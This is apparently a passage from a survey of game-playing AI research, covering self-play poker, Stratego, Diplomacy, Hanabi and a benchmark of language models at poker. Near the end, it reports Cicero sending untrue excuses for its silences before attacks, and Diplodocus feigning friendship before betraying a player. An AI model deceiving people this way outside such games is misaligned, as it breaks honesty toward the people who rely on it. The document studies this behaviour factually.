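Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, noticed that widely used policy-gradient methods already contain similar brakes. The best known is PPO, which people use for many tasks unrelated to games. Most papers on hidden-information games had included PPO only as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had chosen poor settings for it, with too little reward for unpredictability.

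The researchers compared seven methods in five games: a version of liar's dice, and two versions each of three-by-three noughts and crosses and three-by-three Hex, in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable situations, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em, but they are small enough for a computer to find the worst-case opponent exactly. The researchers tried 50 settings for each method in each game, running each setting three times, and then ran each of the best five ten more times, for a total of 7,000 training runs.

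The three generic methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) produced the least exploitable strategies and were about equally good. The CFR-based method was never competitive. The method based on fictitious play and the one behind DeepNash sometimes came close but usually did worse. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues do not call the question settled. Four of their five games are much alike, and they tested only one method from each older family, although dozens of variants exist. All runs stopped after 10 million steps, when every method still seemed to be improving. The researchers also expected the generic methods to win and did the tuning themselves, so they published every run.

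The result applies to CFR combined with neural networks, which has to learn from noisy samples. It does not show that PPO beats the table-based CFR in Libratus. Rudolph and colleagues used a table-based variant of CFR to compute near-equilibrium strategies for comparison, and they call CFR the gold standard for games small enough to fit in a table.

### Beating the best Stratego player

The strongest evidence for simple self-play comes from Stratego, a game in which players know where the opposing pieces are but not what they are. When one piece moves onto an opposing piece, both are revealed and at least one is captured. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program that learned the game from scratch for a few thousand dollars. They put the cost of earlier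 industrial research on Stratego in the millions.

Ataraxos has one network that arranges the pieces at the start and another that chooses moves and predicts the result. Both learned by self-play with the two brakes described above, using strong penalties and large steps early in training, then weaker penalties and smaller steps later. A third network, trained on the finished program's games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The right answers are available for training because the program played both sides of those games.

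To choose a move, Ataraxos draws several plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from this belief network. It plays out the candidate moves in each one and estimates how good the resulting positions are. It then uses these estimates to update its strategy once more, as in training but only for the current decision, and picks a move at random according to the updated probabilities. It never lists all the possible arrangements, so it avoids the limit that applies to DeepStack and ReBeL.

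Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos over 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had a probability of about 0.00026 of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach between them, but this should have helped him.

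The match gave Niemeijer some of the advantages Libratus's opponents had. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Like Libratus, Ataraxos beat a leading expert without modeling that expert's mistakes. But twenty games are a weak test for hidden flaws, since KataGo's many games against people had not revealed the ring attack. Stratego is far too large to calculate Ataraxos's exploitability exactly, so it is unknown, as Libratus's is.

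The same design also set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the three-player game dou dizhu. Sokota and colleagues did not need a new theory for each game. But Ataraxos is no more end-to-end than AlphaZero, because each game still needed a fast simulator and programmers wrote the search procedure.

### More search for Stratego-style programs

Ataraxos makes only one update before each move. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that this limits the harm a bad estimate can do, but also limits how much the program can gain from thinking longer. Their alternative continues training from the current position.

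The opponent may not have played as expected earlier, so Sandholm and the other two researchers reused the idea of Libratus's augmented subgame, again with estimates as the fixed payoffs. A small temporary network learns when the opponent should take the payoff and when to play on, so the program, unlike Libratus, never has to write out the whole subgame.

The penalty for moving away from a reference strategy also gives some protection against exploitation. Kubicek and colleagues prove that if the reference strategy has exploitability *ε* and the penalty has weight *η*, solving the whole game with this penalty gives a strategy with exploitability of at most *ε* + *M*√(4*ε*/*η*), where *M* is the largest payoff. With *M* and *η* equal to 1 and an *ε* of 0.01, the limit is 0.21, so the new strategy could be much more exploitable than the reference. The limit shrinks to zero as the reference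 strategy approaches equilibrium. The proof does not fully cover strategies in the form that neural networks produce.

In Battleship, a program with this extra training won more than 80% of its games against one without it. In small games, the method helped weak strategies a lot and made strong ones very slightly worse. Self-play seems to have replaced the blueprint's simplified game more completely than it has replaced search, which still benefits from ideas developed for poker.

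### Self-play in full no-limit hold'em

Sokota and colleagues do not report results for poker. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, however, Fan and Farina (2026) tested a similar self-play method on the full game of two-player no-limit poker. They found that PPO has a weakness that matters more in poker than in most tasks.

PPO estimates how good an action was from what happened afterwards, including the program's own later choices. Suppose a program makes a sensible bet, later bluffs, as its strategy sometimes requires, and loses to an opponent with a strong hand. The usual calculation can count part of that loss against the earlier bet. In most tasks, this noise fades as the program settles on one best action, but a poker program must keep randomizing its choices, so the noise remains however accurate its value estimates become.

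Fan and Farina's method, VRPO, averages over every action the program might have taken later instead of using only the one it chose. During training, the network that estimates values receives both players' cards, but the network that plays does not. In three of the games that Rudolph and colleagues used, VRPO was at least 15% less exploitable than PPO and other generic methods, with about 5% more computation.

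They then trained it on no-limit hold'em for 63 hours with four graphics cards. It played a million hands against a 2022 version of Slumbot and won by 33 ± 19 mbb/game. If the ±19 is one standard error, as in the paper's results for dou dizhu, the result is 1.7 standard errors from zero. Fan and Farina say it is not a decisive win.

The result is still notable because VRPO did not search during play and had no blueprint, no groups of similar hands and no menu of bets taken from other programs. AlphaHoldem, an earlier self-play program, needed a restricted set of bets to cope with the huge range of possible wins and losses. VRPO can run on hardware costing a few thousand dollars and plays about as well as the last champion of the annual computer competition.

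VRPO is probably still well short of the best programs. Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/game and the commercial program GTO Wizard AI beat it by 194, and both search during play. Results against a common opponent can mislead, as the comparison of ReBeL with Libratus showed, but a gap of more than 140 mbb/game is large. VRPO's narrow win over Slumbot also does not mean that it is hard to exploit, since an older version of Slumbot did well against other programs and was very exploitable.

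### How well do language models play?

General language models, by contrast, learn poker mostly by reading about it. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them in March 2026 at heads-up no-limit hold'em, with the same stacks and blinds as the Libratus match. The opponent was GTO Wizard AI, which trained by self-play on hundreds of millions of hands and computes its strategy during play. The company that owns GTO Wizard AI ran the tests.

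Each model played 5,000 hands. It received a written account of the hand so far and had to reply with an action and its reasoning, without a calculator or other tools. The benchmark uses AIVAT to remove much of the luck, which makes 5,000 hands about as informative as 50,000 ordinary ones. The table converts some of the scores to mbb/game.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
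| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 125 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
| Folding every hand | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |
| Random actions | −2,849 ± 300 |

GPT-4 lost about twice as much as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost about a quarter as much. It may have been no worse than Slumbot, which lost to the same opponent by 194 ± 41 in a separate match. All of these models date from March 2026 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

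Some losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, and then carried the error through the rest of the hand. The models also tended to decide how to play each hand separately, without considering which other hands they would play the same way. For example, GPT-5.3 reraised before the flop only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have folded almost any weaker hand.

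*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports similar problems. The models made factual mistakes, relied on rules of thumb, and sometimes chose actions that contradicted principles they had explained correctly.

GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark hardly penalizes a model for taking reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this and think the models are probably very exploitable. An opponent who studied GPT-5.3 might win much more than 160 mbb/game.

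Tournaments between language models are even harder to interpret, because they only rank the models against one another, and the winner may have played well or just made fewer blunders than the rest. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day event with nine chatbots, which generally played well but had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced another tournament in February 2026, in which eight leading models played heads-up no-limit hold'em on a Google-backed platform.

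### What PokerSkill's authors wrote by hand

Two months after the benchmark appeared, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut the losses of three language models by 49% to 61% without training them, using a large set of hand-written poker rules. Experienced players among the researchers contributed to the rules.

| Hand-written part | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Tables for 12 situations before the flop | How often to raise, call or fold with each starting hand |
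| About 60 betting patterns | What the actions so far suggest about the opponent's hand, and how to respond |
| 23 classes of hand | How strong a hand or an unfinished flush or straight is on these shared cards |
| Attack and defence budgets, with 46 thresholds for bet sizes | How much more betting or calling the hand can support |
| General principles and advice on the last card | When to bluff, when to keep the pot small and which cards make a bluff more likely to work |

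Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, finds the relevant rules and puts only those in the model's prompt, which leaves the model much less opportunity to misread a hand. The code also works out which actions are reasonable, mainly from a budget for each class of hand. Each budget has one allowance for betting and another for calling, and every bet uses up an amount that depends on its size relative to the pot. A pair made with the highest shared card might support two rounds of betting and three of calling, while a weaker pair might have to fold after one or two. The model then chooses from the remaining actions.

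Li and colleagues also tested the rules without a language model, using a program that always took the first action on the list. The margins of error are one standard error, and every result comes from play against GTO Wizard AI.

| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
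| No language model | | −132 ± 19 |

GPT-5.5 and the rules each lost 132 on their own but only 57 together, so each seems to have supplied something the other lacked. This improvement over the rules alone is about 2.7 standard errors. For the two Claude models, the improvement is at most 1.5 standard errors, so the rules may account for most of their performance. The program without a model was also a crude way to use the rules. A better method of choosing among the permitted actions might have narrowed the gap without any language model.

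PokerSkill relies indirectly on solvers, although its subtitle says that language models can play expert-level poker "without Training or Solvers". The subtitle is accurate only about play itself. The experts who wrote the rules had spent years studying solver strategies, and they used that knowledge to write tables for play before the flop that reproduce the frequencies solvers compute. Much of the knowledge in the written advice given to the model therefore came originally from equilibrium computation. The models' training data probably also included a good deal of solver analysis.

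PokerSkill is therefore poor evidence that hand-crafted poker knowledge can compete with computed strategies, since much of its knowledge came from those strategies. It does show that such knowledge can still be useful in 2026, because a model trained on a lot of writing about poker played much better when people told it which principle applied to the current hand.

"Expert-level" is also generous. No human experts played against PokerSkill, and a loss of 57 mbb/game is slightly more than the 50 that a professional traditionally aims to win. Li and colleagues did not measure its exploitability. Because they have published the code, an opponent could look up how much betting it takes to make PokerSkill fold each class of hand, and bet accordingly.

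## Does the lesson hold with more players or shared interests?

Self-play without human data was enough to beat professionals at six-player poker. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need allies to make progress, programs did well among human players only when they also learned from records of human games.

### Why two-player zero-sum games are a special case

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium strategy does not need to know which equilibrium the opponent has learned. Every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game, so two players using strategies from different equilibria still earn exactly that value, and neither can gain by switching. A program can therefore train only against copies of itself and then play safely against an unfamiliar opponent.

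Games with shared interests lack this protection. Suppose two partners each choose A or B without talking, and both earn 1 if their choices match.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **Choose B** | 0 each | 1 each |

An agent that trains with a copy of itself will settle on A or B, more or less by accident, and then earn 1 every time. If an agent that settled on A is paired with one that settled on B, they earn nothing. Training longer would not help, because each already has a perfect score with its own copy.

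Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, use a version in which each agent scores 2 if they match on A and 1 if they match on B. Two agents can get stuck on B, since either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. They also prove that a newcomer cannot count on cooperating with a group just because its members are rational and cooperate well with one another. The newcomer needs some knowledge of the group's conventions, which it can gain by watching members play together. The number of examples it needs to copy them exactly could grow exponentially with the length of the game. It needs far fewer if it imitates them only until it and its partner have reached a good pattern, and then keeps to that pattern.

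With three or more players, the guarantee fails even when nobody shares an interest. In the Lemonade Stand game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If the ring is a clock face, three players might each learn a different equilibrium. One learns 12, 4 and 8 and takes 12; another learns 1, 5 and 9 and takes 1; the third learns 3, 7 and 11 and takes 11. All three have followed an equilibrium, yet the player at 12 has a rival one hour away on each side. As Facebook AI points out, a player in such a game can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy.

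### Pluribus: six players without a guarantee

Six-player hold'em has the same theoretical problem, and CFR may not even reach an equilibrium in it. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating elite professionals. Their program, Pluribus, computed a blueprint by self-play in a simplified game, as Libratus had, then searched for a better strategy during each hand.

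Libratus searched to the end of the hand, but the rest of the hand grows exponentially with the number of players, so Pluribus used depth-limited search, which stops early. In Brown and Sandholm's earlier two-player version, only the opponent could choose among strategies for the rest of the hand, which made the program too cautious. Pluribus let every remaining player choose among four: the blueprint and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), stopping early probably reduced computation and memory by at least five orders of magnitude.

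Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, compared with roughly 3 million for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm put the cost at about $144 at cloud prices. Pluribus used no graphics processors and played on two ordinary processors.

Thirteen professionals, including all four of Libratus's opponents, took turns playing against Pluribus in groups of five. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus.

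| Format | Hands | Pluribus's advantage (mbb/game) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 |

These figures use AIVAT, which made the hands about nine times as informative. Even so, the first result is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. It passes the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used (p = 0.028) but would narrowly fail a two-sided test at the same 95% level. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and counting them would have raised the win rate to 50.9. Pluribus was probably better than these players, but the evidence is weaker than for Libratus.

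The five-copy games help test whether the Lemonade Stand problem arises in poker. Five players who share one equilibrium might put a stranger at a disadvantage even without colluding. But the lone professionals lost only 32.7 mbb/game, and a lone Pluribus did well among people, so poker strategies learned separately seem to work well enough together. One likely reason is that poker gives players little to coordinate on, since most fold early in a hand and the rules forbid teaming up.

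### Diplomacy with and without human games

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and whoever holds 18 wins. On each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and a support order works only if it matches the attacker's move exactly. Allies therefore face the A-or-B problem on every turn, with far more options. Because only one player can win, each ally also has to expect betrayal.

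Researchers began with the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk. If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 10 centres facing three survivors with 8 each scores 100/292, or 34%. The average over seven players is always 14.3%.

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), Gray, Lerer and colleagues trained a network to imitate the moves of above-average players in 46,148 online games. Their program, SearchBot, used this network as its blueprint. On each turn it listed likely actions for every player, usually five for each unit, and computed an approximate equilibrium for that turn alone, assuming that everyone would play like the imitation network afterwards. It computed the equilibrium with regret matching, the rule CFR uses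 to turn regrets into probabilities. In 116 anonymous games against people, SearchBot scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2, and ranked 17th of 901 players on the website.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, removed the human games. Their program DORA started with random networks and learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, but with an equilibrium computation on each turn in place of tree search. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it scored 78% against top players over 26 games, after a correction for luck, although they could practise against it as much as they liked. (It was still far from an exact equilibrium. An adversary trained against it won at least 86% of the time.)

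With seven players, the same method produced a program that could play well only with programs like itself. The researchers tested this by seating one copy of a program with six copies of another. One program they included started from human games before learning by self-play, and it kept using the human-trained network to suggest moves.

| One copy of | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six self-play programs from a human start |
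|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (separate training runs) | 2.2% |
| Self-play from a human start | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

In the middle entry, two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training could not play well with each other. Because both were strong among their own copies, the problem was different conventions rather than weak play. Human data also mattered more than general strength. The program that started from human data did very well among SearchBots but almost as badly as SearchBot among DORAs.

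### Diplodocus: a penalty for straying from human play

Starting from human games does not keep a program compatible with people, because self-play gradually carries it away from their habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, prevented this with a permanent penalty. In their program Diplodocus, each player's strategy π maximizes

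*u*(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ)

Here *u* is the expected score, τ is the strategy of a network that imitates people, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Magnetic mirror descent uses the same kind of penalty, and here the reference strategy is human play.

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an unusual one 10%, and the unusual move would raise the expected score by 5 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives the unusual move a probability of only 15%. At 0.01 it gives 94%, and at 0.0001 almost 100%.

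Diplodocus models the other players with values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some stick closely to human habits and others mostly seek the best move. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001. In live play, human data therefore affects Diplodocus's predictions about other players much more than it restricts Diplodocus's own moves.

The researchers ran 200 games, each with one program and six people who did not know which player was the program. Sixty-two people took part.

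| Player | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best response to the imitation network | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| The most active of the leading human players | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different penalties, ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. DORA's score was about average, although it had been better than top players in the two-player game. It finished 2.8 standard errors behind Diplodocus-High. Diplodocus-High led the best-response program by less than one standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate the two. Their games between programs show a clear difference, with the two versions of Diplodocus scoring 28% and 29% and the best-response program 18%.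 An earlier program that only imitated people scored 6% in those games.

### Cicero: negotiation in language

In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn. Self-play alone won't work for this, because two agents that invent their own code have no reason to arrive at English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero, their 2022 program that combines a planner with a language model. They trained the planner by self-play, again with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour, and the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games.

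The two parts are linked by what the researchers call intents, which are sets of moves for a message's sender and recipient. For each message in the training data, another model estimated which moves the two players would make if the conversation ended there. The language model learned to write messages that fitted those moves. During a game, the planner predicts what everyone will do and chooses moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing, and the language model turns them into a message. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position. In a test of 126 situations, before any filtering, experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model without intents or information about the board.

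Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

It is less clear how much Cicero's messages contributed to its success. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games with people. Cicero won nearly all of them, but the players could reliably tell that it was a program, and it persuaded and deceived people less than they did one another. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three of the copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained them only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while starting as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. However, copies of Cicero share the same habits, so they may have less to settle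 by talking than Cicero has with six strangers.

### How the Diplomacy programs used people's expectations

Dharna and colleagues include an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Diplodocus often played Germany, traditionally a land power, with a fleet. This left its western border open to France, but most French players did not attack, because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat.

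In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players would normally take as an act of war, then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units unnecessarily. Zijlstra read this as an offer of friendship and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus immediately attacked him. The program chooses its moves afresh each turn, so it may not have planned the betrayal when it made the friendly moves. But those moves misled Zijlstra only because he knew what they usually mean between people.

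Cicero tended to go silent when it planned to attack a player. Its messages had to match its plans, but any honest message would have given the attack away, so the filters rejected it. If Cicero still wanted to work with that player afterwards, it often apologized for not having seen their message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from people who write the same thing after a silence. The excuse was untrue, but the honesty rule covered only planned moves. Players usually accepted the excuse the first time.

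These programs come closer than Libratus to exploiting people. Unlike Libratus, Diplodocus computed its moves against a model of human play, so different habits in the data would have led to different moves. However, the model represented people in general, not the particular players in each game.

Diplodocus did not play in a human style either, even though it used human data. Zijlstra learned from it to fight harder for easily defended regions when under attack, but still finds its opening as Germany too risky to copy in full.

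### Hanabi and Overcooked: cooperating with unfamiliar partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see everyone's cards except their own, and depend on their teammates' limited hints. Good teams give hints a second meaning. One team might treat a hint about a player's newest card as an instruction to play it, while another might treat it as a warning to keep it. Either code can work, but partners who use different codes will ruin the game. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which plain self-play agents did poorly at Hanabi with people or human-like partners.

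The video game Overcooked presents a similar problem with movement instead of hints. Partners share a kitchen and have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way, which they can do in several equally good ways.

One remedy uses no human data. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, a strong enough reward for unpredictability leads every training run to the same strategy. Agents from separate runs then score as well with each other as with their own copies.

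The game in which matching on A scores 2 and matching on B scores 1 shows how this can work. Without the reward, two agents that both start out choosing B most of the time will settle on B. With a reward weight of 1, both end up choosing A about 80% of the time, wherever they started. They average only 1.33 because they sometimes choose differently, but if each then always takes its most likely action, both choose A and score 2. When A and B score the same, the method leaves both agents choosing each option half the time, so they match only half the time. Nothing in the rules favours either option, so partners who cannot communicate need a convention from outside the game.

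In the cooperative games Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai, the strength of this reward had a very large effect on how well separately trained agents worked together. The method set a new record for such pairs in Hanabi. But the partners had learned by the same method, so each was a much more familiar partner to the other than a person would be.

### What Ataraxos's team results show

Ataraxos, which learned Stratego by self-play and search, holds the records for Hanabi played with copies of itself. Sokota and colleagues ran 10,000 games with each number of players.

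| Players | Average score (of 25) | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 78% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 90% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58% |

These scores leave little room for improvement, but they are almost no evidence of how well Ataraxos would play with strangers, since the same agent played every position. Ataraxos could even be unusually dependent on familiar partners, because it infers hidden information with a network trained on its own games and so interprets a hint as if another Ataraxos had given it. A wrong guess about a partner in Hanabi hurts the whole team, while a wrong guess about an unfamiliar opponent in Stratego reduces Ataraxos's advantage.

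Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, tries to get rid of their cards before either of two allied peasants does. Over 10,000 deals, each played twice with the roles swapped, Ataraxos beat the previous best program, PerfectDou, by 0.199 points per game, with a standard error of 0.015. It beat an older program, DouZero, by 0.350. As landlord, Ataraxos faced two peasants that had learned by another method, so the result shows that it can play against unfamiliar opponents. As a peasant, however, its ally was always a copy of itself.

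Testing Ataraxos with unfamiliar partners would be simple, because Sokota and colleagues have published their code. Researchers could pair an Ataraxos peasant with a PerfectDou peasant, or have one copy of Ataraxos play Hanabi with people.

### When a program needs to know how people play

Human data is necessary when what counts as a good move depends on which of several equally sensible sets of habits the other players have. Good moves in chess and two-player poker don't depend on this, at least for a program designed only to secure the value of the game. Human games can still speed up early training or help a program exploit its opponents, but permanently constraining the program to play like humans would mostly make it weaker. A penalty for straying from human play, for example, would have discouraged Libratus's overbets.

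In Diplomacy, an excellent attack fails if the ally supports a different one, so people's habits matter as much as the map. The imitation program's 6% suggests that copying those habits is a poor way to win. Diplodocus did better by using them mainly to predict other players' moves, then looking for the strongest reply.

In Hanabi, whether the lesson holds depends on who the other players are. When Ataraxos plays with copies of itself, it gets a nearly perfect score without any human data, and making it give hints as people do would probably lower that score. To play with people, it would need to interpret their hints correctly.
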